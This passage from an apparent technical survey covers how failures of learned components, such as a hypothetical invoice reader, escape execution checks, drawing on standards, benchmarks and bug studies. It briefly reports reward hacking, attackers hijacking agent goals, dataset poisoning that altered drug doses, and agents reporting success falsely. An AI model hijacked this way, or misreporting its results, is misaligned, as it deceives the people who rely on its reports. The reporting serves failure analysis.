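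The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took a different approach for road vehicles in the two standards behind Burton's separation of faults from insufficiencies. The introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists three examples of what can cause dangerous behavior without a malfunction: a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, one that is not robust to variations in sensor input, and a decision-making algorithm that behaves in ways people don't expect. It adds that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

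The standard calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. According to ISO's abstract, it can lie in the specification of the whole vehicle's behavior, or in the specification or performance of one electronic part. As in Burton's chain, a triggering condition exposes it. For instance, low sun might be the triggering condition that makes a camera system miss a pedestrian, and someone could be hurt even though the system worked exactly as its makers built it.

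In the 2004 vocabulary, the missed pedestrian is a content failure of the camera system. ISO 21448 separates "hazards due to failures" from hazards due to insufficiencies, so by its wording the camera system has not failed. This separation is useful because a manufacturer can't close an investigation by showing that every part worked as designed. But the standard's test is whether the risk from a hazard is unreasonable, which excludes wrong outputs that endanger nobody, however often they happen. That would exclude nearly all of an invoice classifier's mistakes.

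ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in vehicles and addresses dangerous behavior caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, which include the trained model. "Output insufficiency" is a useful term for a learned component because it describes a defect in the model's output without implying that anything in the model malfunctioned. The term doesn't specify how many wrong outputs are too many. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on limiting how often output insufficiencies occur and another on the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments.

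The wording of both documents may change. ISO has approved work on a second edition of ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February 2026.

### Correct by the specification and wrong for the user

So far it has been clear which of the classifier's decisions were wrong. But suppose the developers specified in writing that the classifier should release an invoice if its supplier, order number and amount match a purchase order. A supplier then sends the same invoice twice by mistake. Both copies match the order, so the classifier releases both and the company pays twice.

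The second release complies with the written requirement. If the testers labeled their invoices by the same rule, it also counts as correct in the accuracy figure, so the classifier could score 100% and still release every duplicate.

The 2004 definitions cover this case because they tie correct service to the system's function. The classifier's function is to stop payments the company shouldn't make, so the second release is a failure, and it reveals a fault in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an omission fault, since the rule left out duplicates. They distinguish it from commission faults in specifications, such as misinterpretations and unwarranted assumptions. The definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 gives no clear answer, because the "required function" could mean what the company wrote down or what it needed.

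Safety engineers face the same problem when a system meets its specification but harms someone else. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, driving at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two meters per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a bus to reach its turn meets the first requirement but violates the second. Developers can test for this violation only if someone has anticipated the encounter with the bus.

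When failure is defined by function, people can disagree about what the function was. A vendor that sold the classifier could reply that it delivered what the contract described. The vendor might be right about that even if the service failed, as the company claims.

Such disagreement also makes rates uncertain. Suppose the company has a language model summarize 1,000 supplier contracts and accepts up to 5% bad summaries. One reviewer finds 45 of them unacceptable and another finds 70. Whether there has been a dependability failure then depends on the reviewer, and a larger sample won't resolve the difference. A definition based on written limits avoids this argument where the limits apply, but it doesn't help with the duplicate invoice.

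### Reliability and robustness

Another approach is to classify wrong outputs by the weakness they reveal. Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, attribute a model's failures to a lack of either reliability or robustness. Reliability usually concerns the inputs a model was built for, and robustness concerns inputs that depart from them, such as a blurred scan. A developer can therefore test reliability on typical invoices and robustness on deliberately spoiled ones.

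*Extending AI Failure Modes*, an online article that adapts the formalism of Heim and colleagues to the way companies manage AI, writes the condition for a failure as

metric(*x*) > *δ*

where *δ* is the largest acceptable value. This form can express either of the 2004 terms. If *x* is one invoice and the metric is the number of euros lost on it, a *δ* of 1 excuses a rounding mistake but not a duplicate payment, and the formula picks out service failures. If *x* is a month of invoices and the metric is the share of wrong decisions, a *δ* of 0.05 picks out the dependability failure. The formula is precise, but the difficult decisions lie in choosing the metric and the threshold.

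Researchers do not agree on how reliability and robustness are related. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats robustness as one part of an agent's reliability. It divides robustness into resilience to infrastructure faults such as timeouts, to harmless changes in the environment such as a new date format, and to rewording of a request. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" lacks resilience to rewording.

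*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* proposes adding the two weaknesses together. It starts from the largest failure probability that the system's safety analysis allows, and divides it between failures due to fragility and failures on ordinary inputs the model has not seen before:

*R* = *R*(robustness) + *R*(generalization)

If the analysis allows a total failure probability of 0.05 and poor robustness accounts for 0.02, the model may fail on ordinary new inputs with a probability of at most 0.03. Both kinds of failure count toward one total on the argument that poor robustness reflects an inadequate description of the inputs the model would meet. Aviation likewise treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as a defect in the requirements.

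The decimal comma example shows why this position is sensible. The invoice reader's training set contained a few invoices with decimal commas, so one could call its mistake a lack of reliability on a rare but normal input. If the specification mentioned only decimal points, the same mistake would be a lack of robustness to an unusual input. The developers could reclassify the mistake by editing the specification, without changing the model or the company's loss.

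### Sorting by cause, intent or effect

An older objection applies to any classification by cause. As Procter and Feiler report, Chris Walter and Neeraj Suri argued in 2003 that schemes such as Laprie's, a forerunner of the 2004 taxonomy, can put the same fault into different classes in different systems. For example, the invoice reader's developers would record an internal development fault, while the team maintaining the payment program would record an external one. The objection applies to the taxonomy's classes of faults but much less to its classes of failures, which describe how the service went wrong.

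*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, divides failures mainly by intent. An adversary causes an intentional failure, and the catalogue lists 11 kinds of attack. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". The catalogue lists six kinds, including changes in the environment, incomplete testing and reward hacking, where a system exploits a gap between its stated reward and the true one.

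The catalogue's division of failures by intent made sense for its readers, who included lawyers and security staff. It helps them decide whether to look for an attacker, but it explains less about what went wrong. In one of the catalogue's examples, researchers added malicious records to a medical dataset until they made up 8% of it, which changed the recommended dose of a blood thinner by about 75% for half the patients. If a hospital had entered the same records by mistake, the doses would have been just as wrong and the repair would have been the same. In seven of the 11 kinds of attack, the attacker does not violate the usual rules of access, so there may be no break-in to reveal the intent.

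Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems. Microsoft's later work on agents no longer divides failures by intent. The whitepaper itself, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists effects separately. It uses one name for the effect when an agent pursues a purpose its user did not want, whether the cause is flawed data or manipulation by an attacker.

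Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories, based on a year of simulated attacks on working agents. Nearly all concern attacks, as one would expect from that evidence, so their number is weak evidence of how often agents fail without an attacker. The first version of the taxonomy did not clearly separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the aim of redirecting its goal. One of the new categories, goal hijacking, covers the redirection.

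Procter and Feiler argue in general for classifying errors by their effects. The possible causes of a wrong message are practically endless, but at a given level of detail an engineer can list the ways a message can be wrong. A component's behavior also depends only on the message it receives, not on what produced that message. Engineers can therefore analyze one component at a time and sometimes treat accidents and attacks together.

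Procter and Feiler's library treats each message as a value and a delivery time, and compares both with the correct range. Its value and timing errors correspond to the content and timing failures of the 2004 taxonomy, and it adds omissions for messages that never arrive. Because these classes are based on effects, an error's class does not change when an investigator revises an opinion about its cause. However, the classes can miss some harms. Procter and Feiler point out that a leak of privileged data has no equivalent among conventional safety errors, and they were experimenting with classes that depend less strictly on effects.

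Effects are also a poor guide to repair. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy for the infrastructure that runs language models, describes two problems that both produce a "too many requests" error. In one, many clients retry at the same moment, and the remedy is to make them wait for random intervals. In the other, the server never frees resources it has reserved, and someone must fix the server. *FailureAtlas* therefore sorts failures by the layer where they arise and by how detectable they are. It leaves out severity on the grounds that detectability almost entirely determines it. That may hold for serving infrastructure, but it doesn't hold for the invoice classifier, where a wrongly held invoice and a wrongly released one can both go unnoticed even though one costs far more than the other.

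*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) instead sorts the failures of agent systems by remedy, according to whether a developer should repair the harness, change an agent's role or supply knowledge about the task. This helps whoever makes the repair, but Walter and Suri's objection also applies here, because the available remedies differ between systems. For example, a company that bought its invoice reader cannot retrain it.

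Effects are thus a better basis than causes for deciding whether a failure has occurred, and causes become important once someone has to prevent the next one. But classifying by effect assumes an observer who knows the correct value. Procter and Feiler's library therefore divides errors in single values by whether the system itself could detect them. Detectable errors include a value of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, and a value outside its possible range, such as a percentage above 100. Other errors are undetectable with the information the component has. For example, the payment program could not detect the error in the German supplier's 13,250 euros.

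## Why execution checks miss the failures of learned components

The payment program accepted 13,250 euros because the company could plausibly owe that amount. Execution checks can reject only outputs that could not be correct for any invoice, such as text in a numeric field. Whether these checks are enough depends on how often a component's failures produce such outputs.

### Well-formed outputs and correct outputs

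Suppose a component receives an input *x* and returns an output *y*. Let *W* be the set of well-formed outputs, those that pass every execution check. An exception, a timeout or an empty reply counts as an output outside *W*. Let *C*(*x*) be the set of correct outputs for *x*. This set usually contains one amount when *x* is an invoice and many answers when *x* is a request for a summary.

*W* is the same for every invoice, but *C*(*x*) changes from one invoice to the next. An execution check tests *y* and ignores *x*, so it fires only when *y* is outside *W*. The component fails whenever *y* is outside *C*(*x*). The share of failures that the check signals is therefore

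*s* = P(*y* ∉ *W* | *y* ∉ *C*(*x*))

where ∉ means "is not in". If every correct output is well formed, the formula simplifies to the rate of malformed outputs divided by the rate of failures:

*s* = P(*y* ∉ *W*) / P(*y* ∉ *C*(*x*))

That condition usually holds, but a badly chosen check can violate it. For example, a rule that amounts must be positive would raise a false alarm by rejecting a correctly read credit note.

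The following numbers are invented. A hand-written parser and a learned reader each process 1,000 invoices.

| | Hand-written parser | Learned reader |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 50 |
| Failures with a crash or malformed output | 15 | 2 |
| Signaled share *s* | 75% | 4% |
| Unsignaled failures | 5 | 48 |

The reader has 9.6 times as many unsignaled failures as the parser, because it fails 2.5 times as often and each failure is 3.84 times as likely to go unsignaled. If the company replaced the parser with the reader and watched only the alarms, it would see them drop from 15 to 2 and might well conclude that the reader was better.

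In the older vocabulary, *s* is the coverage of the execution checks when one relies on them to catch all failures. The checks reject every malformed output, but their coverage is low because the component does not fail only by returning malformed outputs, as this reliance assumes.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) separates explicit failure signals, such as timeouts, exceptions and invalid schemas, from implicit ones, such as contradictory evidence or unsupported conclusions. It defines a related measure, the silent failure rate, as the number of undetected incorrect outputs divided by all completed outputs. This rate is 0.5% for the parser (5 out of 985) and 4.8% for the reader (48 out of 998).

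Both measures are necessary. A much better reader might fail only three times in 1,000, always by returning a well-formed but wrong amount. Its signaled share would be zero, yet it would have fewer unsignaled failures than the parser. A low *s* doesn't make a component bad, but it means that a month without execution errors is almost no evidence that the component is working.

### Why a trained model rarely returns a malformed output

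Python's `float` converts some strings to numbers and raises an exception on the rest. A neural network doesn't reject inputs this way. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the highest, so one built to sort invoices and other documents will also assign a document class to a photograph of a cat. Whatever text it is given, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picks a token. Either kind of model declines to answer only if its developers trained it to or added a rule for it.

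Training then pushes the output into *W*. All 50,000 invoices in the reader's training set were labelled with a well-formed amount, but only 50 contained a decimal comma. The reader therefore had a thousand times as many examples of the right format as of decimal commas, which helps explain why it learned the format but still misread the German invoice.

Applying the formula for *s* to published benchmarks gives an estimate of the signaled share. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 language models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for a record that fitted the schema. It reports how often each model's response passed the schema check and how often every field exactly matched the correct answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 passed the schema check 99.97% of the time but was fully correct only 48.6% of the time, so its signaled share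 is well under 1%. The share is about 23% for GPT-OSS-20B, which failed the schema check most often, and the median across the 21 models is a little under 5%.

These estimates are somewhat too low, because exact matching counts some harmless differences as failures. A model that writes "USA" where the answer key has "United States" gets no credit, though few users would call that a failure. If half of the median model's well-formed mismatches were harmless, its signaled share would rise from about 5% to 9%. Other mismatches are plainly wrong. In one meeting transcript, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

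The signaled share also depends on the type of input. For the model Gemma-4-31B, it is about 11% on text, under 1% on scanned documents and 23% on meeting transcripts. For GPT-OSS-20B, it reaches 46% on the transcripts. That model often broke the schema there, and every model almost always got at least one field wrong. A single figure would therefore be misleading for one model, and even more so for learned components in general.

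### Forcing the output into a schema

Developers can stop malformed outputs altogether by constraining the model while it writes. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes constrained decoding as the dominant way to enforce structured outputs. At each step, software works out which tokens could come next without violating the schema, and removes the others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the resulting probability of a token as

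*p*′(token) ∝ *p*(token) × 1[the token is valid]

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other, and the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The formula does not use the correct answer. If the learned reader in the invented example had to write a number, its two malformed outputs would become two numbers. The reader would still fail 50 times unless one of those numbers happened to be the right amount, and the share of its failures that are signaled would drop from 4% to zero.

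In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured this effect in three small language models on simple problems, such as counting the balls left in a box. Each model answered the same problems twice, once with a prompt that asked for a certain format and once with constrained decoding. Each method produced 3,000 outputs.

| | Format requested in the prompt | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 61.5% | 100.0% |
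| Well formed and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Well formed but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Signaled share of failures (calculated) | 44% | 0% |

Enforcing the output format eliminated more than 1,100 malformed outputs, but the number of failures rose slightly. Some of the malformed outputs had contained the right answer. Enforcement also lowered the share of right answers in any format from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, one of the three models gave more correct answers with the format enforced. On true-or-false logic problems, enforcement raised the share of outputs that were both well formed and correct from 27.2% to 33.3%, even though the share of right answers in any format fell.

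In a second test, one of the models turned requests into calendar entries. It produced valid entries every time under both methods, so the signaled share was zero. But 91.5% of the entries were right when the prompt only asked for the format, compared with 48.0% when the software enforced it. Nearly all the extra mistakes were wrong durations. For a request to schedule 30 minutes with someone named Leo, the model returned an entry that a calendar program would have booked, with the right person, date, time and topic but a length of 180 minutes.

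Ray's models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and scored accuracy and format separately. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when software forced one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, to answer mathematics problems in XML, a common data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. In place of an answer, it sometimes wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which passes the format check because it is valid XML content.

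Enforcement is also imperfect in practice. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the three large providers it covers each support only part of the standard schema language and can reject a complex schema outright, which is at least a signaled failure. Even on schemas the providers accepted, GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% with enforcement. Singh and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4 followed the schema less often on meeting transcripts when the provider enforced it. The safest claim is therefore that constrained decoding takes the signaled share to zero when it works as advertised.

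Schemas are still useful. A program that needs a number can't use a paragraph, and a schema prevents that failure. But the pass rate of a schema check can be misleading as a measure of quality. In Ray's main test, that rate rose by 38.5 points while the answers got worse.

### The oracle problem

Catching the remaining failures requires a way to determine whether *y* is in *C*(*x*). Software testers call this an oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. The problem is much older than language models. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) dealt with programs that have no oracle, or whose correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. People often write a program because they don't know the answer, so they can't check its output against a known answer.

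In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An ordinary execution check is complete, because correct outputs are well formed, but it is very far from sound, because it also accepts many incorrect outputs.

Barr and colleagues call a check of this kind an implicit oracle. It relies on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a mistake, so it works for nearly all programs without a specification or any familiarity with the task. Testers use it in fuzzing, where they feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and wait for it to crash. Fuzzing would be of little use on the learned reader, because the reader would return a well-formed amount for each page of random input. The tester would see no crash and would learn nothing about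 the failure on the German invoice.

Testers need more knowledge to use other oracles. An earlier version of a program can serve as an oracle for the new one, but if two versions of the reader return different outputs for an invoice, the company can't tell from that alone which is right. Metamorphic testing uses a known relation between outputs. For example, printing an invoice in another font should not change the amount the reader returns. The reader would pass this test on the German invoice if it returned 13,250 euros in every font.

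When no automatic oracle is available, a person has to check the output. A clerk can tell at a glance that the German supplier asked for 132.50 euros, but if a clerk had to look at every invoice, the company would not need the invoice reader.

This problem tends to be severe in learned components because developers usually choose them for tasks where nobody can write down rules for the correct output. A short program that could decide whether an amount was right for any invoice would almost be an invoice reader itself. The exceptions are tasks in which an answer is much easier to check than to find, such as proving theorems in a formal language.

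### Gray failure in cloud systems

A similar gap between checks and service occurs in large data centers, even without learned components. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Such systems have detectors that look for broken parts and trigger repairs. The most troublesome incidents often involved a part that was working badly but had not clearly stopped, so the detectors reported no problem.

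In one type of incident, a faulty driver cut a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) off from the network. The detector relied on regular "heartbeat" messages from the machine, but these traveled through the physical computer that hosted it, not over the broken connection, so they kept arriving. Repairs began only after a customer complained.

Huang and colleagues define gray failure by comparing how an observer inside the system judges its health with how each application that uses the system judges it.

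| | The application finds no problem | The application finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer finds no problem** | Healthy, or a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **The observer finds a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Crash or other obvious failure |

They call the disagreement differential observability. The learned reader's misread comma belongs in the same cell as the faulty driver. The execution checks correspond to the observer and the company's accounts department to the application, and only the accounts department is worse off. In both cases the check tests for something that usually accompanies good service, a heartbeat or a valid number, and passes because that signal is present even though the service is bad.

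The comparison is less exact for how the failures develop. Huang and colleagues found that gray failures often get worse until the system goes down and the observer notices. A memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it, typically ends this way. Misreading commas does not make the invoice reader more likely to crash, so the errors could continue for as long as German invoices arrive.

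The remedies also apply only partly to learned components. Huang and colleagues recommend that engineers monitor several signs of health and send probes that imitate what applications do, such as messages that measure the delay between servers. The company could similarly add test invoices with known amounts. But while a short delay is good for almost any application, a correct reading of one invoice is weak evidence that the next will be correct. The test invoices would reveal the comma problem only if someone had thought to include a comma.

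Wu describes the "fail-plausible" reports of language models as an escalation of gray failure, because they give the person in charge a false account, whereas gray failure only leaves the cloud engineer without a warning. This description fits a fluent story about a crisis that never happened, but it fits the invoice reader less well, since 13,250 euros is no more persuasive than the 13 euros that `parseFloat` returned.

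### What randomness adds

Language models can fail without signaling an error even when random sampling is turned off. Singh and colleagues ran all 21 of their models this way, and the schema check still missed most of the wrong records. Random sampling can even help expose a failure, because if a model gives two different amounts for the same invoice, at least one must be wrong.

Randomness makes a single run a poor guide to a system's performance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents on 500 programming tasks, using twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting. They ran each combination ten times without changing anything. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and turning sampling off did not remove the variation. A developer who changed a prompt and saw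 the score rise by two points would have no good reason to credit the prompt.

Standard statistics give the number of runs that a reliable comparison needs. Suppose an agent used to succeed in 90% of its runs, and its developers want to know whether an update has reduced this to 87%. They want a false alarm in only 5% of cases where nothing has changed (the significance level), and they want to detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time (the power). With independent runs, the number required for each version is approximately

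*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With *p*₁ = 0.90 and *p*₂ = 0.87,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

So the developers need about 1,770 runs each of the old and new versions. With 100 runs of each, the worse version would score higher in roughly one comparison out of five. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 89% takes nearly 15,000.

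The calculation allows for a change in either direction. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after an update, checks only whether the new version is worse, which reduces the required number of runs to about 1,395 per version.

Repeating the same few tasks is not an adequate substitute for testing more tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that extra runs on the same tasks bring diminishing returns. They average out random variation within each task but not the differences between tasks. In the extreme case, a component that always succeeds on some invoices and always fails on others gives the same result however often one repeats the test.

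Published comparisons often concern even smaller differences. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) looks at methods that improve an agent automatically, and takes its examples from the margins of victory reported in nine papers. A quarter of those margins were 1.2 points or less. Establishing a gap of 1.2 points would require between 33 and 181 full runs of each method, depending on the benchmark, while a gap of 6.6 points would require two to six.

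Unsignaled failures make each run take more work to judge, though the number of runs stays the same. Software could count the failures in all 3,540 runs with almost no human effort if every failure were a crash. When someone has to spend three minutes reading each output, the comparison takes 177 hours. A company is then likely to use a smaller sample, in which a three-point fall can easily go unnoticed.

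### A difference of degree

Conventional software fails in the same way. A hand-written parser that uses `parseFloat` causes an underpayment without any warning, and the oracle problem would probably not have become a research field if wrong outputs from ordinary programs always raised errors. Of 694 publications on test oracles that Barr and colleagues collected for the years 1978 to 2012, only 76 were about implicit oracles such as crashes. Most of the others dealt with ways of judging what a program should have done.

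Evidence from systems that contain language models also supports the objection. Wu classifies only four of 22 silent incidents as fabrications. In one of the four, the call to the language model failed, and a simple text filter in a script produced the false report by presenting leftover headings as a weekly review. The other 18 incidents had more familiar causes, such as scripts that suppressed error messages and jobs that nobody had scheduled. Wu studied only silent incidents, so these figures don't show what share of all failures was silent. They do show that conventional code can cause many silent failures on its own.

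Conventional faults can also show up only in the text a model produces. *FailureAtlas* describes a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first, that let text from one customer's session leak into another's. No infrastructure alarm went off, and the researchers found the leak only because they happened to be measuring whether an agent kept the same persona over time.

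Many failures in machine-learning systems, however, are easy to notice. Training code stops when two arrays have incompatible shapes, and a server stops when it runs out of memory. Wu notes that failures of the services that run language models usually appear as outages or delays, which are easy to see. A learned component's mistake can also cause a visible failure later. If the invoice reader gets a supplier's account number wrong, the bank may reject the payment because no such account exists. The claim that failures often raise no error is therefore much stronger for a learned component's output than for the whole system around it.

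The notation from the start of the section also supports the objection, because developers decide what belongs in *W*. Suppose the company compares each amount with the purchase order and this catches 36 of the reader's 48 well-formed mistakes. The signaled share rises from 4% to 76%, slightly above the hand-written parser's 75%, although the model has not changed. But the new check depends on the particular invoice, so it is no longer a pure execution check, and somebody had to know which record to compare the invoice with. A weaker rule, that the lines of an invoice must add up to its total, could miss the mistake on the German invoice, because the sum still comes out right if the reader inflates every amount a hundredfold.

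Hand-written programs and learned components still differ in what they do by default. When a hand-written program meets an input that its author never considered, some step often cannot proceed, and the program raises an exception even though nobody wrote a check for that input. A learned component will usually produce an answer. The missing check is also harder to add to a learned component. Developers can replace `parseFloat` with a stricter function, but no such replacement makes a model trained to read amounts reject the ones it has misread.

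The size of this difference is uncertain. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the signaled share on text records was below 6% for 16 of the 21 models. In Ray's tests, it varied far more with the task. When the prompt merely asked for a format, about 92% of the failures on true-or-false problems were malformed, but none of the failures on calendar entries were. Execution checks can therefore miss most of a model's wrong outputs, and usually did in these tests. But neither set of tests included a hand-written program doing the same task, and the parser's 75% is an invented figure, so the results don't show how much better the checks would have done on conventional code.

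## What bug reports and developer surveys show

Bug reports come from people who were using a whole system when something went wrong, so they show which faults occur in practice and how people notice them. Benchmarks, by contrast, test models on tasks that researchers have chosen. Most of the reports in the studies below come from GitHub, where developers publish code and users open "issues" to describe problems, or from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Researchers filter the reports, read a few hundred of them and sort them into categories.

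### Faults in deep-learning programs

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) classified the faults people introduce when they build neural networks with TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular toolkits at the time. They read 1,059 Stack Overflow discussions, issues and code changes, only 149 of which concerned a fault specific to deep learning. They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who supplied another 226 examples. The taxonomy has 92 kinds of fault in five groups: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the toolkit.

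The interviews turned up a very different mix of faults from the written sources. GitHub and Stack Overflow produced 37 examples of arrays or layer inputs with the wrong shape, while the interviews produced seven. Too little training data or wrong labels came up once in the written sources and 26 times in the interviews. A wrong shape often stops the program with an error message that the developer can paste into a forum, but a problem such as too few decimal commas in the training set produces no error message. Humbatova and colleagues expected this difference, since people can't usually solve a training problem by opening an issue.

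They then asked 21 other developers whether they had encountered each category of fault. The most common was problems with training data, which 95% had encountered. Of those who rated these problems, 78% said they took a lot of effort to identify and fix. Two-thirds had encountered arrays of the wrong shape, but nobody rated those as taking a lot of effort.

The study classified faults by cause rather than effect, so it doesn't report what share of them caused crashes. One interviewee described a fault that didn't cause a crash, in which data had been loaded with its channels in the wrong position. "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did," the interviewee said.

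Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, looked only for silent bugs in the framework itself, which can make a user's program misbehave even when the user's own code is correct. They started from 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras in TensorFlow's repository and kept each bug that someone could reproduce, that the developers had fixed, and that caused no crash, hang or error message. That left 77 bugs, or 6.6% of the reports. The other 93% include user mistakes and bugs that were not reproducible or not fixed, so they did not all involve crashes.

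Wrong calculation was the largest category, with 23 bugs. In one of them, Keras averaged the loss over batches without allowing for a smaller last batch. For a batch of two examples with an average loss of 10 and a last batch of one with a loss of 9, it reported 9.5 instead of the correct 9.67. The other categories were wrong parameter settings (16), misleading displays (15), faults in saving or reloading a model (10), wrong shapes (6), slow or wasteful running (4) and wrong model structure (3). One user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it and reloaded it, and received no warning that its accuracy had fallen to 50%, the same as before training.

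### Bugs in agent software

Newer studies focus on software for building agents. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) classified 409 fixed bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, which provide ready-made harness code. Of these bugs, 54% caused crashes or error messages, and another 11% stopped the framework from starting. A further 28% caused wrong behavior without a crash: unexpected outputs (10% of all bugs), wrong internal states, steps in the wrong order, ignored settings and incomplete logs. In one case, a user's setting for graphics processors had no effect, and all the work ran on the ordinary processor.

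Zhang and colleagues excluded cases in which the code works as intended but the model gets the task wrong, so the 54% does not estimate how often agents crash when they fail. The figure also depends on the choice of frameworks and categories. An earlier study of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, which Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, put crashes at 32% and incorrect functionality or unexpected output at 47%.

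The largest collection is in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026). It contains 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects. The paper describes these items as documented faults from 40 agent systems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the final selection, after reaching 83% accuracy on 68 items that people had labeled. The researchers then drew a random sample of 385, in proportion to four types of project, and read those by hand. Of the 385, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications.

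They found 34 types of fault in 14 categories, which they grouped by the part of the system involved:

| Part of the system | Faults | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Exchanges with the language model (48), the agent's lifecycle and state (38) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpretation of inputs (59) |
| Tools and integration | 62 | Files, databases and other resources (21), access to outside services (19) |
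| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment (72), failure handling (47) |

Many of the faults in the "Reasoning and control" category are ordinary coding and configuration errors rather than mistakes by the model. Examples include a wrong file path in the model's settings and a token counter whose counts differed from the provider's.

The most common of the 12 types of symptom were data and validation errors (22.7%), runtime errors (19.3%) and unhandled exceptions (12.8%), followed by failed builds and failed installations. Anomalies in an agent's behavior, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role, made up 6.8%. Shah and colleagues don't count crashes separately, but nine of the 12 types normally stop something or produce an error, and they account for 310 of the 352 instances tallied (88%).

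Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause (28.0%), followed by changes in external software dependencies (21.9%), the complexity of tracking state (14.1%), unstable interfaces to models (11.6%) and errors that components failed to pass on properly (8.0%). The other seven, rarer causes include ambiguous configuration and outdated documentation, and none of the 12 is a model's mistake about its task.

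To link symptoms with causes, the researchers used association rules. The confidence of a rule X → Y is the share of faults with X that also have Y:

confidence(X → Y) = P(Y | X)

A rule is informative only if this share is well above Y's share of all faults, which the last column of the table lists for comparison.

| Symptom | Root cause | Confidence | Share of this cause overall |
|---|---|---|---|
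| Failed installation | Changed dependencies | 93% (26 of 28) | 22% |
| Failed build | Changed dependencies | 56% (18 of 32) | 22% |
| Anomalous agent behavior | Complexity of state | 50% (12 of 24) | 14% |
| Error in an exchange with the model | Unstable model interface | 45% (10 of 22) | 12% |
| Unhandled exception | Errors not passed on properly | 42% (19 of 45) | 8% |

A failed installation is strong evidence of one particular cause, but any developer would have guessed it. The rule for anomalous behavior is more interesting but much less certain, because it is based on only 24 cases and the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

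Rules from fault types to symptoms are similar. Some are nearly true by definition, such as the rule linking faulty exception handling to unhandled exceptions (67%). Faults in structured data led to data and validation errors 61% of the time. Faults in executing an agent's steps (42%) and faults in calling the model (36%) both led to runtime errors, so a runtime error alone does little to identify the fault.

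145 developers rated how relevant each of the 34 fault types was to their work. The mean rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 of the developers said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. One respondent, R23, asked for syntactic failures to be separated from semantic ones, and said that many failures are cases where "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports success when its code doesn't compile.

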